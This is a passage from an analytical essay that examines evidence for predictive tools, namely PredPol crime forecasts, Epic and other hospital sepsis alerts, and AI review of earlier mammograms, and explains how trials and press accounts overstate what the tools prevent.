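Mohler and his co-authors reported that the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts, and that patrols using it cut crime by 7.4%. They projected savings of about $17 million a year if all of Los Angeles used it. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and five, including those two, held stock in it. The paper discloses this. The trial had a better design than most tests of police technology.

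Every day, the program and a crime analyst each chose 20 boxes per 12-hour shift without seeing the other's choices. In three Los Angeles divisions, officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trials partly overlapped, running between November 2011 and January 2013, and totaled 510 test days.

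To measure accuracy alone, the researchers also ran silent tests, in which officers did not have the boxes being scored. In two districts of Kent, England, patrols received neither map. In Los Angeles's Southwest Division, the researchers scored each method on the days when officers had the other method's map. The table gives the capture rate, here the share of targeted crimes that fell inside a box.

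| Place | Program | Analyst | Map of the past 7 days' crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

The last column is the share of the land that the boxes covered, which is also the share of crimes that randomly placed boxes would capture on average. Dividing the capture rate by this share gives the improvement over chance, which is 85-fold in Maidstone and 3.5-fold in Southwest. Improvement over chance depends heavily on how much empty land lies inside the boundary. Much of Maidstone district is countryside, so a random box there usually lands in a field, and the larger figure does not mean the program was 24 times better there. The comparison with the analysts is more informative.

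The program clearly beat the analysts, and it saved them time, since the one in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the boxes. It also beat a simple count of the past week's crimes. The trial did not compare it with a count of the past year's crimes, which should do well if high-crime blocks mostly stay that way. Mohler and colleagues do cite earlier tests on old records in which models of this kind beat maps of long-term hot spots.

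Even in a successful forecast, very few boxes contained a crime. In Southwest's silent test, the program placed about 4,680 boxes, and 46 crimes occurred inside them, or about one for every hundred boxes.

### Where the 7.4% comes from

The researchers calculated the 7.4% from a fitted line relating the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, rather than by comparing crime on the program's days with crime on the analysts' days. On days with the program's map, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol, or about 17 hours, was associated with one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the 58 that the line predicts for a week with no patrol in the boxes.

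The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with many crimes. More patrol time could therefore coincide with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the three divisions, so if crime fell over the same months for any other reason, the fall would look like an effect of patrol.

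These problems also affect the analysts' days, when the line was only about half as steep and not statistically significant. The difference between the two slopes is some evidence that the program's boxes were better places to patrol, but it is smaller than its own standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The paper's tables also allow the comparison that the random assignment was designed for, which is simply the amount of crime under each map.

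| Division | Crimes per day, program's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Across the three divisions, crime was about 1% lower on the program's days, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The developers' estimates imply a difference of about 4%, which the trial was too small to distinguish from zero. The trial showed that the program predicts crime better than analysts do, but it did not show whether better prediction prevents more crime.

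Later summaries overstate the trial's results. The 7.4% is a reduction compared with no patrol in the boxes, but CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works in criminal justice, describes it as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols and calls the difference statistically significant. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing studies, rates the trial "Very Rigorous; Effective". "Very Rigorous" is fair, but the data don't support "Effective".

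### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested the same idea in 2012 with their own model. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND published an evaluation in 2014. Saunders and Hollywood later evaluated Chicago's list.

Shreveport's model divided the city into squares 400 feet on a side and estimated each one's chance of a property crime in the coming month, using past crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and other indicators. The map showed squares with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. The experiment randomly assigned three police districts to use these maps and three similar districts to carry on as before. All six could pay officers overtime for special patrols. The control districts sent these patrols to places with recent clusters of crime, so the experiment compared a forecast with an ordinary crime map.

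Compared with the same seven months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where officers had the forecasts and by about 24 where they did not. The difference was not statistically significant.

The evaluators offered three explanations. First, with only six districts and crime counts that varied widely from month to month, the test could have missed a real effect. Second, the police did not carry out the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant for agreeing on tactics, and officers' hours on the project fell from 1,149 in June to 351 in December. Third, the idea itself may have been weak, because the forecasts added too little to what the police already knew. The marked squares barely changed from month to month, and researchers riding along with officers heard them say they already knew where the hot spots were.

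The evaluation also includes a result that could be used to advertise the software. In two of the three forecast districts, property crime fell by 35% relative to the control districts over the first four months, a statistically significant drop. RAND's researchers call this analysis exploratory and warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. They chose the period after seeing when patrol hours had dropped. The two districts also shared a more determined commander, who picked his officers and sent out far more patrols, so the maps may have had little to do with the fall in crime. In the third district, which had the same kind of map but fewer patrols, crime did not change significantly.

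CEBCP summarises the Shreveport experiment as "No evidence of an effect", which is accurate but easy to misread as showing that there was no effect. The experiment gives little reason to buy forecasts, but it could not have ruled out a modest benefit.

### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

The harshest assessment of PredPol itself was *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published in 2023 by The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology. Its reporters had found the company's predictions for dozens of cities on an unsecured server and asked those cities' police forces for records of crimes and patrols. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, a town of about 54,000 people, supplied enough patrol data to use.

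From 25 February to 18 December 2018, the software made 80 predictions a day for Plainfield, 23,760 in all. Each specified a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters removed 129 predictions because officers had visited the boxes, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if the police later recorded a crime of the right type, in that box, during that shift. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, which the software grouped together, and 0.1% for burglaries.

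The reporters took care in several ways that favoured the company, such as enlarging every box to 600 feet square to allow for imprecise addresses and locating hundreds of crimes by hand. But they did not work out what success rate would count as good.

The police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period. If the software had placed one box on each of them, its success rate would still have been only 1.4%. The shifts overlapped, so one crime could fall under two predictions, but that raises the maximum to only about 3%. With 80 predictions and roughly one relevant crime a day, a very low success rate was unavoidable. This is the same base-rate problem as in the invented example at the start. The low rate is still a fair criticism of the product, because the company chose to issue 80 boxes a day.

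### What random boxes would have scored

In its account of its method, The Markup concluded that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". It did not publish a score for random guessing, but readers can calculate one from its figures and the size of the town.

Plainfield covers about six square miles, or 167 million square feet. A box of 600 by 600 feet is 360,000 square feet, about 1/465 of the town. The period lasted 297 days, or 7,128 hours, and one shift is about 1/634 of that. The chance that a particular crime falls in a box and shift picked at random is therefore 1/465 × 1/634, or about one in 294,000.

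The police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults. A random box had 139 chances in 294,000 of matching one, or 0.047%. The software made 32 matches in 5,722 predictions, or 0.56%, which is about 12 times as high. Those 32 matches involved only 20 separate crimes because some boxes overlapped, so counting each crime once is more cautious.

| Predicted type | Predictions | Crimes recorded | Crimes the software matched | Crimes random boxes would match | Improvement over chance |
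|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 2.7 | 7 times |
| Burglary | 10,104 | 116 | 8 | 4.0 | 2 times |
| Vehicle theft, gun crime | 7,805 | 81 | 6 | at most 2.1 | at least 3 times |
| All | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | 7 to 9 | 4 to 5 times |

The software was much better than randomly placed boxes at predicting robberies and assaults. For burglaries the evidence is weak, since random boxes that match four on average would match eight or more about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that a random box could land anywhere in town. Boxes confined to streets and buildings would match somewhat more crimes, which would shrink the software's advantage.

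The overall improvement of four to five times is similar to the 3.5 times that the developers measured in Southwest Los Angeles and presented as a success. The two tests had different rules, and Plainfield's was stricter in one respect because the type of crime also had to match. Still, the software seems to have performed about as well in Plainfield as in its developers' published trial. A writer could call the same program "terrible" or "twice as accurate as an analyst", depending on whether they divide its correct predictions by the number of boxes or compare it with a person.

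Chance is a low bar for a police force, however. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of the reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Officers who patrolled only those blocks would have done 11 times as well as chance without any software. That figure is inflated because the researchers identified the blocks from the same 14 years of crime, but it suggests how much a list of high-crime blocks could achieve. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Nobody has compared the software with such a list in Plainfield. The Markup has put its data and code online, so somebody could draw up the list from the first few months of 2018 and test it on the rest.

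The Plainfield police department paid $20,500 for its first year of the software, but officials said that they never used it to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not believe the department had used it "that often, if at all". Even perfect forecasts would have prevented nothing if patrols did not act on them.

Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, about a restaurant robbery that took place ten feet from a prediction box. Guarino did not recognise the incident. It may well have happened, because the software's boxes matched 20 robberies and assaults in ten months, while random boxes would have matched two or three. But nobody prevented the robbery, so the story is evidence only of prediction, and Plainfield did not use the boxes to guide patrols.

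### Patrols that change the evidence

Field data can make such software look more or less accurate than it is. If a burglar sees a police car parked in a predicted box and goes home, the prediction was right, but the records show no crime there. Effective patrols can therefore make the software look less accurate. The Markup dealt with this by scoring only boxes that nobody had patrolled, and the silent tests in Los Angeles and Kent were meant to address the same problem.

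A seller can then present either a rise or a fall in the capture rate as a success. In Southwest Division, the program's rate fell from 4.7% in the silent test to 3.9% when officers patrolled its boxes. Mohler and colleagues read this as a sign of deterrence. They may be right, but the fall amounts to eight crimes out of nearly a thousand, which could be chance. If the rate had risen, a seller could have advertised it as evidence of accuracy.

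Plainfield shows how easily patrols can get false credit. Officers happened to visit 81 predicted boxes, 44 for robbery or assault and 37 for burglary, and the police recorded no matching crime in any of them. At the rate for unpatrolled boxes, about 0.3 matching crimes would be expected across 81 visits, so zero was the most likely result whether or not the officers deterred anyone. The Markup's reporters rightly drew no conclusion from so few visits.

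The opposite error comes from the crime reports. A 2019 US government report found that 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. Other offences, such as drug possession, are recorded mainly when an officer is there to see them. Suppose two blocks each have 100 offences a year, and residents report 40 in each. If officers patrol one block and record another 20 there, the police have 60 offences on record for that block and 40 for the other. The software then sends the patrol back to the same block, and its count stays higher the next year. A test against police records would score this as a correct prediction, although both blocks have the same amount of crime.

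The size of this effect depends on the crime. Victims usually report a stolen car themselves, if only to claim insurance. The Los Angeles trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Robbery and assault are more open to bias, and drug offences much more so. Plainfield's records did not distinguish crimes that the public reported from those that officers found on patrol.

An earlier investigation by The Markup, covering 38 police forces, found that the software sent officers disproportionately to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. This does not by itself prove that the predictions were wrong. Victims in those groups are more likely to report crimes, and the crime rate may also be higher. But police records alone cannot distinguish more crime from more reporting or more policing, so neither can software that learns only from those records. Most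 of the harm from wrong predictions also falls on people in those neighbourhoods. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed and approved an early paper by the company's founders, told The Markup that sending the police to places where crimes do not occur is "a destructive issue".

Arrest counts are poor evidence for or against software meant to prevent crime, because a patrol that deters a burglar produces no arrest. None of the 38 forces could point to an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction, which would count heavily against the software only if its purpose were to catch criminals.

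### After PredPol

Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings or repeated requests for comment. It had earlier warned Elgin's police that the software might not work well in places with little crime. That advice was reasonable and would have applied to Plainfield. By the time the findings appeared, Wired had reported that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction source code.

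Governments still make this kind of claim. On 15 August 2025 the UK government announced an AI crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, and said criminals "face being stopped before they can strike". The map is meant to predict where knife crime is likely and to catch early signs of anti-social behaviour. It would draw on police, council and social services data, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders, so it would combine PredPol's approach with one closer to Chicago's.

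*How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from the British public research funder UKRI, adds theft and violence against women and girls to the list of crimes to "detect, track and predict". *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme* describes the wider programme that includes the second phase, which is to build the national map. The finished map is four years away, so nobody can yet measure its effect on crime.

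The tool's builders could plan the measurement now. They could test its accuracy without showing officers the forecasts, then choose at random the days or districts in which officers see the map. Knife crime is rarer than burglary or car theft, so the trial would have to be much larger than the one in Los Angeles. NIJ's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, a summary by the US agency that paid for that study, recommends a much cheaper check of whether officers with a forecast patrol different places from officers with an ordinary map of past crimes. If they patrol the same streets, the forecast cannot have prevented anything that the ordinary map would not have.

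## Hospital alerts for sepsis

Researchers can test a sepsis alert far more thoroughly than a crime map, because sepsis occurs in several of every hundred hospital stays, while a burglary is rare in any one map box on any one shift. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that happens when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* puts sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021 at about 21.4 million, nearly a third of all deaths.

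Sepsis is usually treated with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But starting treatment early is difficult because early sepsis looks like many other illnesses. "Sepsis is something we can know occurs with certainty after the fact," Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan says in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, adding that it is often unclear while it is happening.

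After a patient dies of sepsis, the chart often shows a fever, a fast pulse and falling blood pressure recorded hours before the first antibiotic. It is therefore easy to claim that a program checking the chart every few minutes would have detected these signs and saved the patient. This claim is stronger than the one about the Boston bombers, because the data are already in the hospital's computer and an effective treatment exists. The doubtful steps in the prevention chain are whether an alert would have given the staff new information and whether it would have made them act sooner.

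### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems makes the electronic patient record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, using a weighted combination of data in the record. A hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anybody outside the company had tested it properly.

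In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
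| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and caught the other 33%. About one in eight of its alerts (12%) was for a patient who had sepsis. The same number of alerts given at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model did a little less than twice as well as chance.

Epic had reported much better results, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 compared with the Michigan figure of 0.63. AUROC, the usual measure of such a model, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

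Most of the gap seems to come from how each side defined sepsis and when they considered it to have started. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh, who worked on the Michigan test, said Epic had in essence built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the useful one, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

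Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would have suited ward doctors and nurses because it sets off fewer false alarms. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also quotes the company's claim that in real time the model "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed".

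The 183 are the right patients to count, because their treatment was late and an alert could have helped. The other 660 patients with alerts got timely antibiotics. But Epic can't rely on both parts of its reply, because the model found those 183 at the low threshold that Epic called unsuitable for most staff, and it would have found fewer at a higher one.

The alerts would also have saved far fewer than the 183 patients they identified. In an invented example, if 15% of those patients died and an alert would have brought treatment forward by five hours in every case, then at 4% an hour, earlier treatment would have averted about five of the 27 deaths. If staff took ten minutes to check each of the 6,971 alerts, they would have worked about 230 hours per life saved, which most hospitals would consider well worth it.

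Staff who see seven false alarms for each real one tend to stop checking the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses were receiving too many.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

Even an alert that comes before sepsis, as the test defines it, may give staff no new information. In a hypothetical case, a doctor thinks at 2.15 p.m. that a feverish patient may have a serious infection, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics in the electronic record. At 2.30 the model recalculates the patient's score. Antibiotics are among its inputs, so the score rises sharply and triggers an alert. At 3.10 new laboratory results show that the patient's organs are not working properly, and the patient now meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher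 who compares the time of the alert with the time the definition was met will record a correct prediction, 40 minutes ahead, although the doctor had acted before the alert appeared.

This is a form of leakage, because the model's inputs reflect the doctor's suspicion of sepsis, which is very close to the answer, even though they contain no information from the future. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy depended on that suspicion. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each patient with sepsis, they found the first order that suggested a clinician already suspected it, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis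 cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

They then scored the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Capture rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

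A seller could truthfully quote an accuracy score of 0.87 from these data, but most of that accuracy came from predictions made after staff had begun to act. Before the first order, 5% of patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so alerts at that stage were barely better than picking patients at random.

The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it reached. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours and so had much more time to reach a high score by chance. The same method probably overstates the model's performance when all predictions count, because stays with sepsis were about three times as long as the others. The model also has less information early in a stay. The typical record held 22 orders at the time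 of the first suspicious order and 79 by the time the patient met the definition.

To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. It scored 0.60 before patients met the definition, almost the same as Epic's 0.62, and 0.51 before the first order. The baseline's accuracy also fell, so part of the problem is that early prediction is hard. The accuracy of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it depended more on what doctors had done.

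Doctors may also recognize sepsis well before a patient meets the formal definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading cases for a study than on a busy ward, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, an alert that comes four hours before the patient meets the definition may come after the clinicians receiving it would have started treatment.

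### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a more flexible kind of model and can adjust to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At each site, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. They also checked it against the first suspicious order.

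| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order as well | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when the model was right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

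The new version is much better than the old one and keeps nearly all its accuracy without help from doctors' orders. Its lead time, or how much earlier it detects sepsis than staff would, is long enough to matter at every site. Citing the 2021 test as proof that such alerts cannot work is out of date. However, in August 2025 Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version.

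The patients without a usable score met the definition within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores at that stage. Including those patients makes the capture rate about 42% instead of 60% at Michigan, and about 54% at Emory.

The number of alerts is still a problem. Precision is far lower when researchers count every score above the threshold, rather than one result per stay, and check whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that count, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a hospital that repeats the alert every 15 minutes will get something like the higher number of alerts.

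Wong and colleagues used a standard definition under which a patient has a suspected infection only if someone took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. In any test of this kind, a patient whom nobody treated does not count as a sepsis case, so no alert for that patient could count as correct. Yet claims that an alert would have saved a life are most often about such patients. The definition can also make a model that is in use look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone who did not need them, the patient may meet the definition because of the alert. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

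### A more accurate model that saves fewer people

Even if a model is accurate and early, its correct flags on past records give only an upper limit on the deaths it could prevent, as the simulation in the opening section showed. Schuler and colleagues warn that these limits can also mislead someone choosing between two models.

Treatment probably doesn't reduce every sepsis patient's risk by the same proportion, so the model that flags more of the deaths may not prevent more of them. In an invented example, 100 patients will die if nothing changes. Fifty are already so ill that earlier antibiotics would make no difference. The other 50 have early, ambiguous signs, and prompt treatment would save 40% of them. Two models each raise 200 false alarms.

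| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill patients flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Early cases flagged, out of 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Capture rate | 70% | 55% |
| Precision | 26% | 22% |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 16 |

Model A is more accurate on both measures but saves six fewer lives. It does well because very ill patients are easy to recognise, so staff are probably already treating them. A hospital that bought Model A would be making a mistake that it couldn't detect from its old records.

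Schuler and colleagues recommend deciding what staff will do after an alert before evaluating the model. If that action already appears in the records, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect on different kinds of patients and use those estimates to design the alert. Otherwise, the hospital needs to run a trial.

### Prompt confirmation in five hospitals

The best-known favourable evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool. It monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals and asked a doctor or nurse to confirm or dismiss each alert. In 2022 its researchers published an analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. This selection avoided much of the timing problem in the early tests of Epic's model.

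After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. This is a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% interval 9.4% to 27.0%), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, prompt answers to alerts were not randomly assigned. Sepsis is easy to confirm in a patient with a high fever and an obvious pneumonia, and fairly easy to treat because the doctor knows which antibiotic to give. A patient with heart failure, kidney disease and a vague complaint may wait longer for confirmation and be more likely to die whatever doctors do. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that patients whose alerts went unanswered may also have had a smaller or overwhelmed team, which would affect their chances with or without the alert.

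An invented example shows how large the effect of such differences could be. Suppose that 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alert does nothing. In 600 patients the infection is obvious, and 12% of them die. In the other 400 it is unclear, and 20% die. Staff promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the unclear ones. Of the 640 patients whose cases are confirmed promptly, about 90 (14.0%) die. Of the other 360, about 62 (17.3%) die. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the TREWS study, even though the alert in this example has no effect.

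The researchers adjusted for the differences they could see in the records, so any remaining difference would have to be unrecorded. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look worst, the study could even understate the benefit. But the size of the result gives some reason for doubt. At 4% an hour, treatment would have to start about five hours earlier to reduce mortality by 18.7%, unless a confirmed alert also leads to closer monitoring and other care.

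Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. They describe the result as an association, as do the TREWS researchers. Later writers have been less careful. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* states that the study "demonstrated" that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted within three hours.

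The study also has a limit that better adjustment would not remove. All 6,877 patients had the alert, so the study compares quick responses to it with slow ones. A hospital considering buying TREWS needs a comparison with having no alert.

Two other studies make that comparison without randomisation. In one, a system called COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses in two emergency departments. Its researchers studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, treated before or after the system was introduced, and used the earlier period to estimate what mortality among the later patients would have been without it. Actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than that estimate, a relative fall of 17%. Treatment came faster only when the nurse who received the alert said she would tell a doctor at once, which is some evidence that the alerts caused the improvement. But the study had no comparison hospital over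 the same months, so other changes could have contributed.

The Advanced Alert Monitor, the general deterioration model that Schuler and colleagues ran over old records, went live at 19 hospitals in stages. Specially trained nurses watched the scores remotely and called the ward's emergency team. After adjustment, mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower at hospitals where the system was running than at those where it was not yet running. This is better evidence because the two groups of hospitals belonged to one organisation and overlapped in time. However, the hospitals that started earlier may have been better prepared.

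*Digital innovation in healthcare*, a British study, shows why comparisons need to account for earlier trends. It covers 718,000 patients in four groups of NHS hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Three of the groups introduced sepsis screening tools, and the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. Mortality had already been changing, however, and after allowing for those trends the researchers found a significant reduction in two of the three groups.

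### The randomised trials

Few developers measure patient outcomes. Only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts did so in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Taj and colleagues searched up to May 2026 and found two randomised trials of such alerts in adult general medicine, both in emergency departments.

A US trial published in 2022 randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis to care with or without an alert visible to doctors and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients with the alert spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those without it. Taj's team judged the trial to be at low risk of bias.

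The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths. To detect a fall as large as COMPOSER's, from about 11% to 9%, researchers would need around 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group. At 4% an hour, the 42 minutes saved would have a smaller effect, averting about three of every 100 deaths.

The protocol for the SCREEN trial, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a planned trial of 65,250 patients on 45 wards, with death in hospital within 90 days as the main outcome. The computer calculated alerts for every ward, but at first no ward could see them. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began to receive the alerts, and nurses and doctors there had to acknowledge each one. Every ward would eventually receive the alerts, and until the last step the wards still waiting served as a comparison.

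Most of the visible alerts came late in the trial, so other changes over time could distort a simple comparison. The trial began in October 2019, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards switched to treating Covid-19 patients. The analysis therefore had to adjust for time. In December 2024 the investigators reported that patients were about 15% less likely to die when staff could see the alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

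The SCREEN trial is good evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but its alert did not use machine learning. It applied qSOFA, a bedside check for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion that a nurse can do in a minute. The benefit must have come from making somebody look at the patient. A company selling a more sophisticated model would have to show that it prevents more deaths than the checklist does.

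The second trial in Taj's review comes closest to that comparison. A Thai hospital randomly assigned emergency department shifts to use either a machine-learning alert or a conventional rule-based one. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% of those treated on machine-learning shifts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% on the other shifts. The median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the machine-learning alert and 50 with the rule-based one. The model was far more accurate than qSOFA, with an AUROC of 0.93, but staff in that department were already treating most patients within the hour. If deaths rise 4% with each hour of delay, giving antibiotics four minutes sooner would avert about one death in 400.

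## Cancers that AI finds on old scans

A sepsis alert gains hours at best, but claims about detecting cancer earlier involve months or years. Researchers usually test a program by running it on old scans that a radiologist judged clear, from people who were later diagnosed with cancer. If the program marks the place where the tumour was later found, its developers can say that it would have caught the disease a year or two sooner. That result alone doesn't show that the patient would have lived.

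Breast screening has the best evidence, because screening programmes keep the old pictures and because Sweden has also run a large randomised trial.

### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, after a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that led to no diagnosis. In programmes that invite women every two years, there are between 0.8 and 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. About half are invisible on the earlier mammogram, even to someone who knows where to look. The rest left either faint signs that a careful radiologist could reasonably have let pass, or signs that the radiologist should have caught.

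Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran a commercial program called Transpara on the last screening mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who later had interval cancers. One of the four authors worked for the company that makes Transpara. The program gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of all screening mammograms get each score. Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer was visible in hindsight and whether the program had marked the right spot.

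| Interval cancers | Number | Top scores expected by chance | Top scores given | Top score and right spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in hindsight | 169 | 17 | 96 | 83 |
| Not visible in hindsight | 260 | 26 | 47 | not counted |
| All | 429 | 43 | 143 | 83 |

The program gave its top score to 143 interval cancers, a third of the total and more than three times as many as expected by chance. But only 83 of those cases also had a mark on a cancer that a radiologist could then see. Lång and colleagues therefore put the potential reduction in interval cancers at 19.3%.

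That figure assumes that every woman with a top score, a tenth of all those screened, would be recalled for more tests. Swedish programmes recall about 3%. The estimate drops to 11.2% with a stricter threshold that would recall 4% of women, and to 4.7% with one that would recall 1%. Lång and colleagues say that a 10% recall rate would be unacceptable and that their estimate is theoretical.

The two radiologists also knew that every woman in the set had cancer. They looked at the screening image before the later diagnostic one, which limits hindsight bias but can't remove it. The Swiss study *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) took more care over this by mixing 90 normal mammograms in with the interval cancers. Its three radiologists found something worth investigating in 31% of the 119 interval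 cancers that the AI could also read, compared with 39% in the Swedish study.

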